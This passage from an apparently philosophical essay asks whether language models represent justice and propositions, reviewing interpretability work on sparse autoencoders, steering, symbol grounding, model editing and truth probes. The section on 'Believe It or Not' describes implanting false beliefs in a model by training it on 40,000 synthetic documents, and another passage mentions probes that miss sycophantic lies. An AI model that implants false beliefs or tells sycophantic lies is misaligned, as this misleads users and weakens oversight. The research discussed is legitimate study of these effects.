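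Sparse autoencoders often do badly in this comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on networks with random weights. In the larger networks, a language model could explain the resulting features about as well as it could explain those from a trained network. One important difference was that most features in the random networks responded to a single word or a few words, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range.

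A feature that is active only for the word "justice" is weak evidence that a model represents justice, since even an untrained network can have one. An untrained network would be much less likely to have a feature that is active for both a rigged trial and a withheld deposit, described in different words.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed part of it at random values, or allowed it to move only slightly from them, and trained the rest. The scores hardly changed:

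| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well a language model can explain the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features predict known properties | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing features edits the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying, because successful editing usually counts as the best evidence that a feature is real. In another test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. Two of Yu and colleagues' four models relied on one of these three types. If justice comes up rarely in a model's training text, an autoencoder could miss it even if the model represents it. So the lack of a convincing justice feature is not good evidence that models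 don't represent justice.

Researchers can also find features that seem relevant only by chance, because there are so many to test. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, studied an autoencoder with 32,768 features. If none of them were related to a topic and we tested each at the usual 5% level, about 1,640 would still appear to be. Enkhbayar tested whether the 512 most active features were related to a film review being positive, comparing each with an artificial decoy that had similar statistics but no connection to the review's tone. Only 129 features showed a clearly stronger relationship than their decoys. This was one small model, and the other 383 features aren't necessarily noise, because they may represent something other than the tone of film reviews.

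Even a real feature can be mislabelled. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active when the model gave disclaimers about being an AI. One can test this label by amplifying the feature and looking for more disclaimers. Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At the strongest setting it gave none, and at an intermediate one it sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. A researcher who tried only one strength would have missed how the effect changes with strength. The "fairness" labels in Yu and colleagues' lists may be just as misleading, since they also come from the texts that activate the features most.

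Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also ran the control that the fairness experiments lack. They suppressed three features at once and compared the effects with those of random vectors that distorted the activations by the same amount. Suppressing the features led the model to fill recipes and instructions with meaningless placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random vectors. The direction of a change to the activations can therefore matter a great deal, even when the size of the change is the same.

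The findings about emotions are the best supported, because they include a test in which the wording barely changed and a prediction about the effect of steering. Lindsey's word vectors clearly outperformed random ones, although it is doubtful whether Claude recognised their content. The fairness vector's effect on the questionnaire may well be real, but we don't know how it compares with the effect of a random vector. The autoencoder features for fairness are the weakest evidence.

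### Testing the fairness vector

We can apply the four questions from the discussion of theories of content to the fairness vector. The vector carries some information about whether a text raises an issue of fairness, though not much in ordinary posts. Where that information exists, later layers could use it, because the projection score is only a weighted sum and they could easily compute something similar.

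It is less certain whether the models use the fairness direction. Steering shows that a model's answers change when researchers push its activations along this direction, possibly to values that would never occur otherwise. It doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody interferes. A stronger test would remove the direction, as Nanda and colleagues removed their network's circles, and check whether the model became worse at recognising unfair acts but not cruel ones. Even that test could mislead us. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that networks often have several routes to the same answer, and one can take over when researchers block another.

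There is no evidence yet that the state can be wrong. The reversed scores in the Llama models are more likely to come from a fault in the researchers' vector than from a mistake by the models. The questionnaire doesn't provide evidence either, because its questions are about opinions and have no correct answers. Harding's test for errors would require a case where a model calls a fair decision unfair, and correcting its score on the vector corrects the verdict.

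### Justice, talk of justice or a family of situations?

A vector that passed all four tests could still represent any of several things. A state that represents talk of justice, for example, should be active for a speech about justice, a news report on the Supreme Court and perhaps the title of a superhero film. Lindsey's vector for "justice" fits this description well, because he made it from a request to talk about the word. The autoencoder feature for laws and court decisions also fits it well.

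Yu and colleagues' vector comes from short descriptions of unfair acts, so it more plausibly represents a family of situations. Whether it represents justice itself depends partly on how wide that family is. If the vector responds only to the kinds of cheating and favouritism in the descriptions, it represents those. If it also responds correctly to kinds of unfairness that the descriptions left out, such as a tax that falls only on people from one village, it becomes harder to say what the cases have in common other than being unfair. The weak results on Reddit suggest that this vector doesn't generalise very far.

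A representation of justice would also have to separate fair cases from unfair ones, which the present vector was not built to do. Researchers could test for this with the method of the Tylenol experiment, changing only X in a sentence such as "Two gardeners weeded the same garden, and one got 100 dollars and the other got X" and measuring how the score changes. If the vector represents talk of justice, the score should stay about the same, since the words hardly change. A vector for unequal treatment should show the least unfairness when X is 100.

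Researchers could then add that the second gardener worked half as long. A vector that represents only unequal pay would still give the lowest unfairness score when the second gardener is paid 100. If justice requires pay in proportion to work, the lowest score should be at 50. But someone who thinks that both gardeners have the same needs and should get the same pay would say 100 is still just. To say whether the model represents justice correctly, researchers would have to decide which view is right. Otherwise, they could only find out which view the model's state matches.

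## Can a concept of justice be learned from text alone?

Children learn about fairness partly from what people tell them and partly from what happens to them, as when a brother takes the bigger slice of cake. A language model trained only on text has no such experiences. Some critics conclude that it can't have a real concept of justice, whatever vectors researchers find inside it.

### Words that lead only to other words

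In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry explains characters using more characters, so the learner could never connect the character for "horse" to an actual horse. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from text alone, but Harnad pointed out that they already knew another language and a good deal about the world.

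English dictionaries have the same problem. Suppose a dictionary defines "just" as "giving people what they deserve", "deserve" as "have a right to", and "right" as "a just claim". These definitions are circular, so someone who knows none of the three words can't learn them from the definitions alone. She has to learn at least one of them in some other way.

Harnad's solution is that people learn some words through their senses and learn the rest from definitions that use those words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", and identify one on first sight. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, puts the smallest set of words that can define all the others in a dictionary at about 1,000, and many different sets would work. But he thinks a model trained only on text hasn't learned even one word through the senses,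 so it lacks the starting words it would need to understand the rest.

Harnad originally directed his objection at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out. He proposed neural networks as part of the solution, because they could learn which features of an image distinguish a horse from a donkey. On his view, the problem with a language model is that it lacks sensory input.

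*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes a similar argument with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and starts impersonating one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. When Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

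Current models give sensible advice about bears, so this hasn't held up as a prediction about behaviour, though the models were trained on far more text about bears than two islanders would ever write. But Bender and Koller's main claim is about meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn this relation, because the text contains only one side of it. Good advice doesn't refute that claim, but it makes it harder to say what the model is missing.

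### Is justice a harder case than horses?

Nobody has seen justice, so sight helps less in learning what justice is than in learning what a horse is. Harnad rejects the idea that abstract words are special. In his view, a definition of "democracy" is grounded if all its content words are, so people can learn the concept from words they have already grounded, but a text-only model can't because it has no grounded words to start from.

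However, he exempts words such as "if", which have rules of use but don't refer to anything. On a conceptual role theory, the imaginary number *i* is similar, so a model could learn it from algebra textbooks. But people also have to apply "justice" to particular trials and wages.

According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), most researchers still think that text alone can't ground meaning, though a growing minority disagree. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives one reason to side with the minority. People who describe a hike tend to use the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together, because mountains, trails and camping go together in the world. So patterns in text partly reproduce patterns in what it describes. Similarly, "bribe" appears near "judge" and "outrage" partly because bribing judges outrages people.

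Text also reflects what people choose to write about. Newspapers from the town described earlier, where nobody objects to slavery, would contain no objections to it. But a child who grew up there would probably not learn to object to it either, despite having all her senses.

### Experience or language?

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and other supporters of grounded cognition hold that thinking about something partly re-enacts experiences of it. Thinking about a dog reactivates some of the experience of seeing, hearing and touching dogs. Thinking about justice might reactivate the anger of losing a rigged game, or the relief when someone owns up. If these re-enactments are part of the concept, a model that has never been angry or relieved lacks part of it.

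Some evidence supports this view. In 2005 Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues weakly stimulated the brain areas that control people's arms or legs while they decided whether strings of letters were words. Stimulating either area affected how quickly people responded to words for actions done with those limbs. Kicking is a much easier case for this view than justice, but in 2011 Stavroula Kousta and colleagues found that people recognise abstract words faster than concrete ones after controlling for familiarity and several other differences. They suggested that this is because abstract words tend to carry more emotion.

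Other psychologists put more weight on language. Anna Borghi and Ferdinand Binkofski argue that, compared with concrete concepts, people need more social interaction to learn abstract concepts and rely more on words when using them. A parent can point at a dog, but usually has to explain why a punishment was unfair. The two views are compatible. In 2009 Mark Andrews and colleagues found that a statistical model using data on both experience and word use predicted people's behaviour better than models using only one.

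The philosopher Guy Dove argues that abstract concepts create three problems for grounded theories. One is generalisation, the problem of how a concept built from particular experiences can cover cases beyond them. A patient with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, could name fewer and fewer species of bird but could still tell that most of them were birds. Some researchers infer that the brain keeps general knowledge in a form that isn't tied to any one sense. If so, part of a person's concept of injustice may be more like what a network could learn from text than Barsalou's theory suggests.

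The problem of flexibility is that people draw on experience more for some uses of a word than for others. For example, several studies found that the brain's motor areas respond to action words used literally but not to those used in metaphors or idioms. Similarly, a judge may feel nothing when she applies a sentencing rule for the hundredth time, but she still has the concept of justice.

Dove's problem of disembodiment is that concepts such as truth, justice and odd number seem remote from any experience. Emotion may help to explain how people grasp justice, but no feeling distinguishes an odd number like 7 from an even one like 8. Such experience therefore can't be necessary for every abstract concept. A critic of text-only models needs a reason to think it is necessary for justice.

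### What comes to mind

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested whether 21 language models associate the same kinds of things with abstract words as people do. It repeated two psychology experiments previously run on people. In one, the models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A hug is something people can sense, friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is only a verbal association.

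Another language model sorted the answers into these four categories, and hand-sorting the answers from three of the models gave similar results. The researchers calculated what share of each noun's properties fell into each category, and how closely each model's shares correlated with people's across all the nouns. A model would score 1 if its shares rose and fell from noun to noun exactly in line with people's, and about 0 if the two were unrelated.

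In the other listing experiment, the models gave five clues to help a partner guess each of 236 abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues also ran a rating task, in which the models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related a word to human emotion. The last column shows how well two groups of people would agree with each other:

| Task | Best model | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
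| Listing four properties | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Giving five clues | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Rating words | 0.76 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

In the first task, the models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, scored highest, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.26.

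The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the human figures compare averages over whole groups. About 30 people gave clues for each word in the second experiment, and their average had a reliability of 0.91. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, one person's reliability is 0.91/(30 − 29 × 0.91), or about 0.25. One person's clues would therefore correlate with the group's average at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. The best model's 0.36 is much closer to 0.48 than to 0.91, but it is still lower, even though the researchers averaged the model's answers over ten attempts.

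The gap between models and people is wider for abstract words, but much of it is also present for concrete words. In the second experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, models scored only 0.29 to 0.53 on concrete words, while people scored above 0.9. This conflicts with their conclusion that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

### Why are the ratings so much better?

The table gives two human figures for the rating task because *The Grounding Gap* reports a limit of 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix. The lower figure is more plausible, since the limits for the individual scales run from 0.62 to 0.91. If it is correct, the best models agree with people's ratings about as well as people agree with each other.

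Chlapanis and colleagues favour the natural interpretation that the models contain information about how words relate to emotion and social life but don't use it as people do unless asked. This is roughly the difference between knowing that funerals are sad and thinking of sadness when someone mentions a funeral.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the rating task included concrete nouns, and it is easy to agree that "banana" has more to do with colour than "justice" does. A fairer test would use the same abstract words for both tasks. In the rating task, even small models rated words for emotional and social content fairly well, but several of the largest did badly on bodily movement, where the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings and people's was only 0.12.

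To test whether the models contain this information, the researchers used sparse autoencoders on two versions of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google. They recorded which features were active just before the last word of simple riddles, such as one about friends who jump out of the dark on your birthday (the answer is "surprise"). They compared those features with people's ratings of the 751 nouns. For most scales, the best feature correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the best of 10,000 unrelated features would be expected to reach only about 0.15.

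Amplifying the feature for social content increased the social properties that the smaller Gemma model listed by 14.7%, and amplifying the one for internal states increased properties of that kind by 9.4%. But some of the features also responded to unrelated words, so they don't represent only emotion or social life. Chlapanis and colleagues regard the amplification only as a check on their labels.

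### Would pictures or a body help?

Training on text alone doesn't explain the whole gap, because many of the models in the study, including Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, can also process images. The three vision versions of Qwen3 scored between 0.27 and 0.30 on the first listing task, compared with 0.31 and 0.37 for the two text-only versions.

Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared text-only Llama models with related models trained on images, giving both the same text questions. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% correctly and its text-only counterpart 68.0%. The larger vision model answered 85.5% correctly and its counterpart 78.8%. The advantage was greatest for questions about concrete things. Image training may therefore help a model more with concrete concepts, such as zebras, than with abstract ones, such as justice, although the paired models may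 also differ in other parts of their training.

Pictures can even mislead a model about abstract words. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked five vision models to rate how concrete words are on a scale from 1 to 5. For abstract words, showing a related photograph increased the typical error of three of the five models. Qwen2.5-VL's typical error, for example, rose from 0.77 to 1.07 points. The models tended to rate words as more concrete when they came with a photograph. In a similar test of how easily words evoke a mental image, photographs didn't impair people's ratings in the same way.

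There seem to be no comparable experiments on whether acting in the world gives a model a better concept of justice. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests why a body might not be enough. It distinguishes three kinds of grounding: through the senses and movement, through reliable information about the world, and through taking part in a community where people ask for and give reasons. The third probably matters most for justice. A warehouse robot constantly gets feedback about the weight of boxes, but it gets feedback about fairness only if someone objects to how it divides the work.

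Chatbots get some feedback of this kind. Developers commonly train them on people's judgements of their answers, so if a model defends an unfair decision, people can rate the answer poorly and the training changes the model's weights. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn by predicting text, so it doesn't cover such training. But the model has nothing at stake when someone calls it unfair, and on Barsalou's view it still lacks the experience of unfairness.

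### Is it the same concept?

If Barsalou is right that re-enacted experience is part of the concept, then a model without experiences has a different concept of justice from ours, or none. But the listing experiments can't establish that he is right, because people with the same concept often think of different things. A lawyer asked about justice might list "statute" and "appeal" while her client lists "anger" and "my brother", and they could still agree about what is just in every case.

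The models' concepts may be poorer in some respects. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that language models can understand language abstractly but miss deeper meanings because they lack bodily and emotional experience. Their poor ratings for bodily movement fit this claim. Their good ratings for emotional and social content, which matter more for justice, don't fit it. So *The Grounding Gap* is best read as showing that the models have much of the same information as people but use it differently.

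Whether the difference matters for justice depends on how models judge cases, which neither the listing nor the rating tasks measured. Human-like associations may not be important for such judgements. If they were, we might expect the models with the most human-like lists to be among the best at reasoning in general, but Qwen3 8B, a small model, came second of 21 on the first listing task, while the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6 came fifteenth.

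## Do language models store propositions as well as concepts?

To judge a case, a model needs more than the concept of justice. "The lawyer bribed the judge" and "The judge bribed the lawyer" involve the same concepts but accuse different people, so a list of the concepts active in a model wouldn't distinguish them. The list also wouldn't show whether the model believes that the lawyer bribed the judge, has the bribe as a goal, or is only supposing that it happened in order to work out what punishment the lawyer would face.

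Chalmers therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which investigates what concepts a system uses, from propositional interpretability, which investigates its attitudes to propositions. The research on numbers and fairness described so far is mostly conceptual, and it leaves out the difference between believing something and having it as a goal. In one of his examples, a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group may simply be well informed, but a system that has those refusals as a goal is dangerous.

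### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes building a second system for what he calls thought logging. It would take a model's weights and activations, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, and list the model's attitudes as they change. During a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

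A complete log of a model's attitudes may be impossible, because the model, like a person, arguably believes infinitely many things that follow from what it has learned. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active or important.

Current methods are also poorly suited to the job. Probes need labelled examples, and researchers normally train a separate probe for each proposition, so probes won't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders can turn up unexpected features, but they can't have a feature for every proposition. The largest one Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, while 10,000 people and 10,000 towns are enough to form 100 million propositions about who lives where. Many models write out their reasoning in sentences before answering, but this reasoning can misdescribe or omit what led to the answer. Most of these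 methods are also aimed at something like belief, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals or suppositions.

### Locating and editing a fact

Much of the evidence about stored propositions comes from attempts to find a fact in a model's weights and change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way of locating facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability that a model completes this with "Seattle" is 0.923, but adding random noise to the activations for "The Space Needle" reduces it to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those layers were carrying the information.

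Meng and colleagues also introduced an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that a name leads to a different answer. Suppose a layer receives the numbers (1, 0) when the model processes "Eiffel Tower" and outputs (3, 1), which later layers turn into "Paris". ROME changes the weights that multiply the first number so that the layer outputs (1, 3), which later layers turn into "Rome". If the layer receives (0, 1) for another name, its output stays the same. After an edit like this, a model generated text that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. However, Chalmers notes that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower".

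A successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found almost no connection between where tracing locates a fact and where editing it works best. ROME's average score for producing the new answer was 99% in its usual layer and above 96% in every other layer they tried except the last. In the usual layer, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

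It is also doubtful that such edits change a proposition. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine recent methods. In one example, the editor changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also answers "English" when the prompt ends in "is not". All nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. They also did much worse when the model had to say whether the new fact was true or false.

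This is unsurprising given how the edit works. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations for "Darrieux" are the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit ties the name to "English", and any difference between asserting and denying has to come from later processing. The result would be less damaging if unedited models of the same size also ignored "not". As it stands, it suggests that the methods mostly create an association, so Gallistel's complaint that an association isn't a fact seems fair.

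Standard tests had hidden many of the failures of model editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that edits succeeded 38.5% of the time in realistic question answering, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. In the older tests, if the correct answer was "Horacio Coppola" and the model got the first name wrong, the test supplied "Horacio" and checked whether "Coppola" came next. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that followed. When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, the success rate fell to about 10%.

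### Teaching a model something false

Ordinary training can change much more than one association. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents set in a world where some false claim is true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on them along with ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then gave the trained model tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

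Across 24 false claims, the trained models usually relied on the new claim in such tasks, and they defended it when another model argued against it. A leading editing method did poorly throughout. Stating the claim in a carefully written prompt worked well in the practical tasks, but the model often gave the claim up under pressure. The trained models seemed to believe the claim, while the prompted model seemed only to go along with it.

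Even training didn't always produce a stable belief. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Keeping track of who did what

A model also has to represent facts that it has just read. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could use probes to recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations for a black piece on square e4 to those for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represented and used the proposition that a black piece was on e4.

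But an Othello board has only 64 squares, so a network could have a separate state for every fact about a square. A language model has to combine familiar concepts in new ways, which researchers call binding. Given the text "Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in France," it has to pair Greg with Italy and Ana with France. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that bound concepts share values in a particular part of the activation space. For example, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" might both include the tag (1, 0), and those for "Ana" and "France" the tag (0, 1). In 2024 Feng and colleagues used this idea to build a probe that identifies names and countries, checks which are bound together, and outputs propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

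A shared tag isn't enough to represent every proposition. The lawyer and the judge would share a tag in both sentences about the bribe, so the model also needs some way to represent who bribed whom. Feng's probe avoids this problem because a person can live in a country but not the other way around.

Models may also use several methods to retrieve what they have bound. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) starts from the prevailing view that a model retrieves by position. Asked where Ana lives, the model would find that Ana was in the second pair and then retrieve that pair's country. The paper proposes two alternatives, a lexical mechanism, which looks for the pair containing "Ana", and a reflexive one, in which "France" has a pointer to itself that the model can follow later. The lexical mechanism can't answer a question like "Who lives in France?" The answer is "Ana", but the model processed "Ana"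 before it reached "France", so its activations for "Ana" can't record the country. Williams and colleagues still list as an open question how states that represent objects and properties combine into states that represent facts.

### Four conditions for a belief

Binding could explain how a model represents that Greg lives in Italy, but not how it represents this as true. Many researchers have looked for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. They usually train a probe on labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." It computes a weighted sum of the activations, s, much as the fairness score did, and converts it into a probability:

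p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that the statement is true, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always scores false statements higher than true ones gets 0.

Finding such a direction doesn't show that a model has beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Two of them, coherence between claims and uniformity across subjects, were discussed earlier. The other two are accuracy, meaning that the state is mostly correct about things the model should know, and use, meaning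 that the model relies on the state to decide what to write.

Their example of use is a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should start recommending something worse, such as a newspaper.

Accuracy is the easiest condition to meet. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on statements about animals, and all four reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. They reached only 0.50 to 0.58 when the same network had random weights, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

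Coherence is harder, as tests on negated statements show. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts were only 40% to 60% accurate on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran this kind of test at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar ones. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it scored false statements above true ones almost every time. We would expect this from a probe that detects whether a city and a country match, since "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair but is false. By the middle layers, the same type of probe handled negation well.

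Bao and colleagues found that larger and newer models handle negation better. They trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. But a probe can beat chance and still make many errors, and they tested the smaller models only at layer 12 or 13. Poulis and colleagues found that truth was still mixed up with the presence of "not" at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the apparent incoherence may come from probing too early a layer.

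The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer because a supposedly expert user prefers another. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many truth directions, some general and some specific to one subject.

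Poulis and colleagues found another limit when a model has to count. One of their statements is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The information was therefore partly available, but in a different direction from the one the first probe learned. The models were small, and the researchers didn't check whether the models themselves could answer the questions.

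The evidence is weakest for the condition that the model uses the representation. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions on 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one subject made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to a wrong one, while the general direction made it about 7% less likely. They suggest that a probe might combine several specific directions into one general score even though the model never does. The general direction could then be useful for detecting falsehoods even if the model doesn't rely on it.

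### Truth or plausibility?

A truth probe might detect something that usually accompanies truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can train probes only on statements whose truth is settled. Such statements are also widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe could track either of these properties instead of truth.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented documents that presented false claims as true. Ordinary truth probes then usually classified those claims as true and the real facts as false, except when the claims were absurd. Most people don't believe these claims, so the probes can't just be tracking popular opinion. They could still be tracking what the training documents present as true, which is harder to separate from belief because a model trained on text has little else to base its beliefs on.

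The probes also classified claims as true when the researchers had only put them in the prompt, even though the models often abandoned those claims when challenged. A high probe score may therefore mean only that the model is treating something as true for the moment. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. One of them relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios, which might help a model distinguish supposing from believing, and on features for how normal a text seems, which are closer to plausibility.

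The ethical statements that Ying and colleagues used raise a similar worry. "I told the jury the correct information" describes good behaviour, but without a speaker it is neither true nor false. If the direction that separates true statements from false ones also separates good behaviour from bad, it may represent something broader than truth, such as what people would approve of or expect.

Rewording a statement can also change its plausibility without changing the proposition it expresses. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote statements by adding typos, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. The less familiar the wording was to a model, the worse the probes separated true statements from false ones, even when the researchers trained new probes on the rewritten statements. This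 also happened with questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. If a model had a state for the proposition itself, we would expect "Snow is white" and its French translation to produce that state about equally well.

Still, plausibility doesn't fully explain the results. One of their datasets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a probe trained on it scored at least 0.75 with the original wording. Many misconceptions sound plausible, so the probe must have picked up something besides plausibility, possibly including signs that people often debunk a claim.

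### Stored propositions or dispositions?

On one reading of these results, language models have roughly what Fodor described, a representation of a proposition that the model can use in different ways. Binding would combine the parts of the proposition, and a truth direction would help to distinguish propositions the model treats as true from those it only represents. The Othello network fits this reading well, because when researchers changed the internal state that corresponded to one fact, the network's moves changed accordingly.

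On the other reading, a model has dispositions that we find convenient to describe with propositions, much as the measurement view suggests. The model that learned about cakes writes recipes, programs ovens and argues with critics in ways that make sense if cakes bake at 450°F. We can summarise this behaviour by saying that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F, but there need not be a single part of the model that represents that proposition. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation.

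The gravity example seems to favour dispositions over stored propositions. If the model had "gravity follows an inverse cube law" in its belief box, it should accept the claim whether it is solving a problem or criticising a text. Chalmers compares such unstable answers to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief but leans different ways in different contexts. A defender of stored propositions could reply that the model has stored both laws and that different questions retrieve different ones. People sometimes do this too, as when they write last year's date on a form although they know what year it is.

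The case that language models represent propositions is much stronger for activations than for weights. While a model is processing text, researchers can sometimes identify which name it has paired with which country. Nobody has found an equivalent in the weights for facts learned in training, and methods presented as editing single facts turned out mostly to edit associations. The dispositional reading is therefore currently safer for weights.

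It doesn't help Egnor much, because the model's dispositions have a physical basis in its weights. To show that a model also stores the proposition as a separate item, researchers would need to find a small set of weights that controls it. Altering those weights should appropriately change the model's answers to questions phrased with "is" and "is not", to the reversed question and to the French translation, without changing its answers about unrelated facts.

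## Is there a fact about what a physical state represents?

Suppose researchers found the weights that control a model's answers about who bribed the judge. A critic could accept the finding and still deny that those weights are about bribery, because some other subject might fit them equally well. The American philosopher James Ross gave this objection its most careful form in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). He used arithmetic as his example instead of justice because it is clearer in arithmetic what counts as following one rule rather than another.

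### Plus and quus

Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument, which has a simple structure:

1. Formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. Therefore formal thinking is not a physical process.

Formal thinking means reasoning in arithmetic and logic. It is determinate if there is a fact about which rule the thinker is following, and this fact excludes every rule that would give a different answer in at least one case.

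Ross supported the second premise with an example from the American philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have misunderstood your own past use of "plus". Perhaps you always meant "quus", which Kripke defined like this:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

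| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum you have done so far fits both columns. You may remember thinking "I mean addition", but the sceptic can ask what you meant by "addition". Adding larger numbers wouldn't help, because the sceptic can replace 57 with a number larger than any you have used. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which operation you meant.

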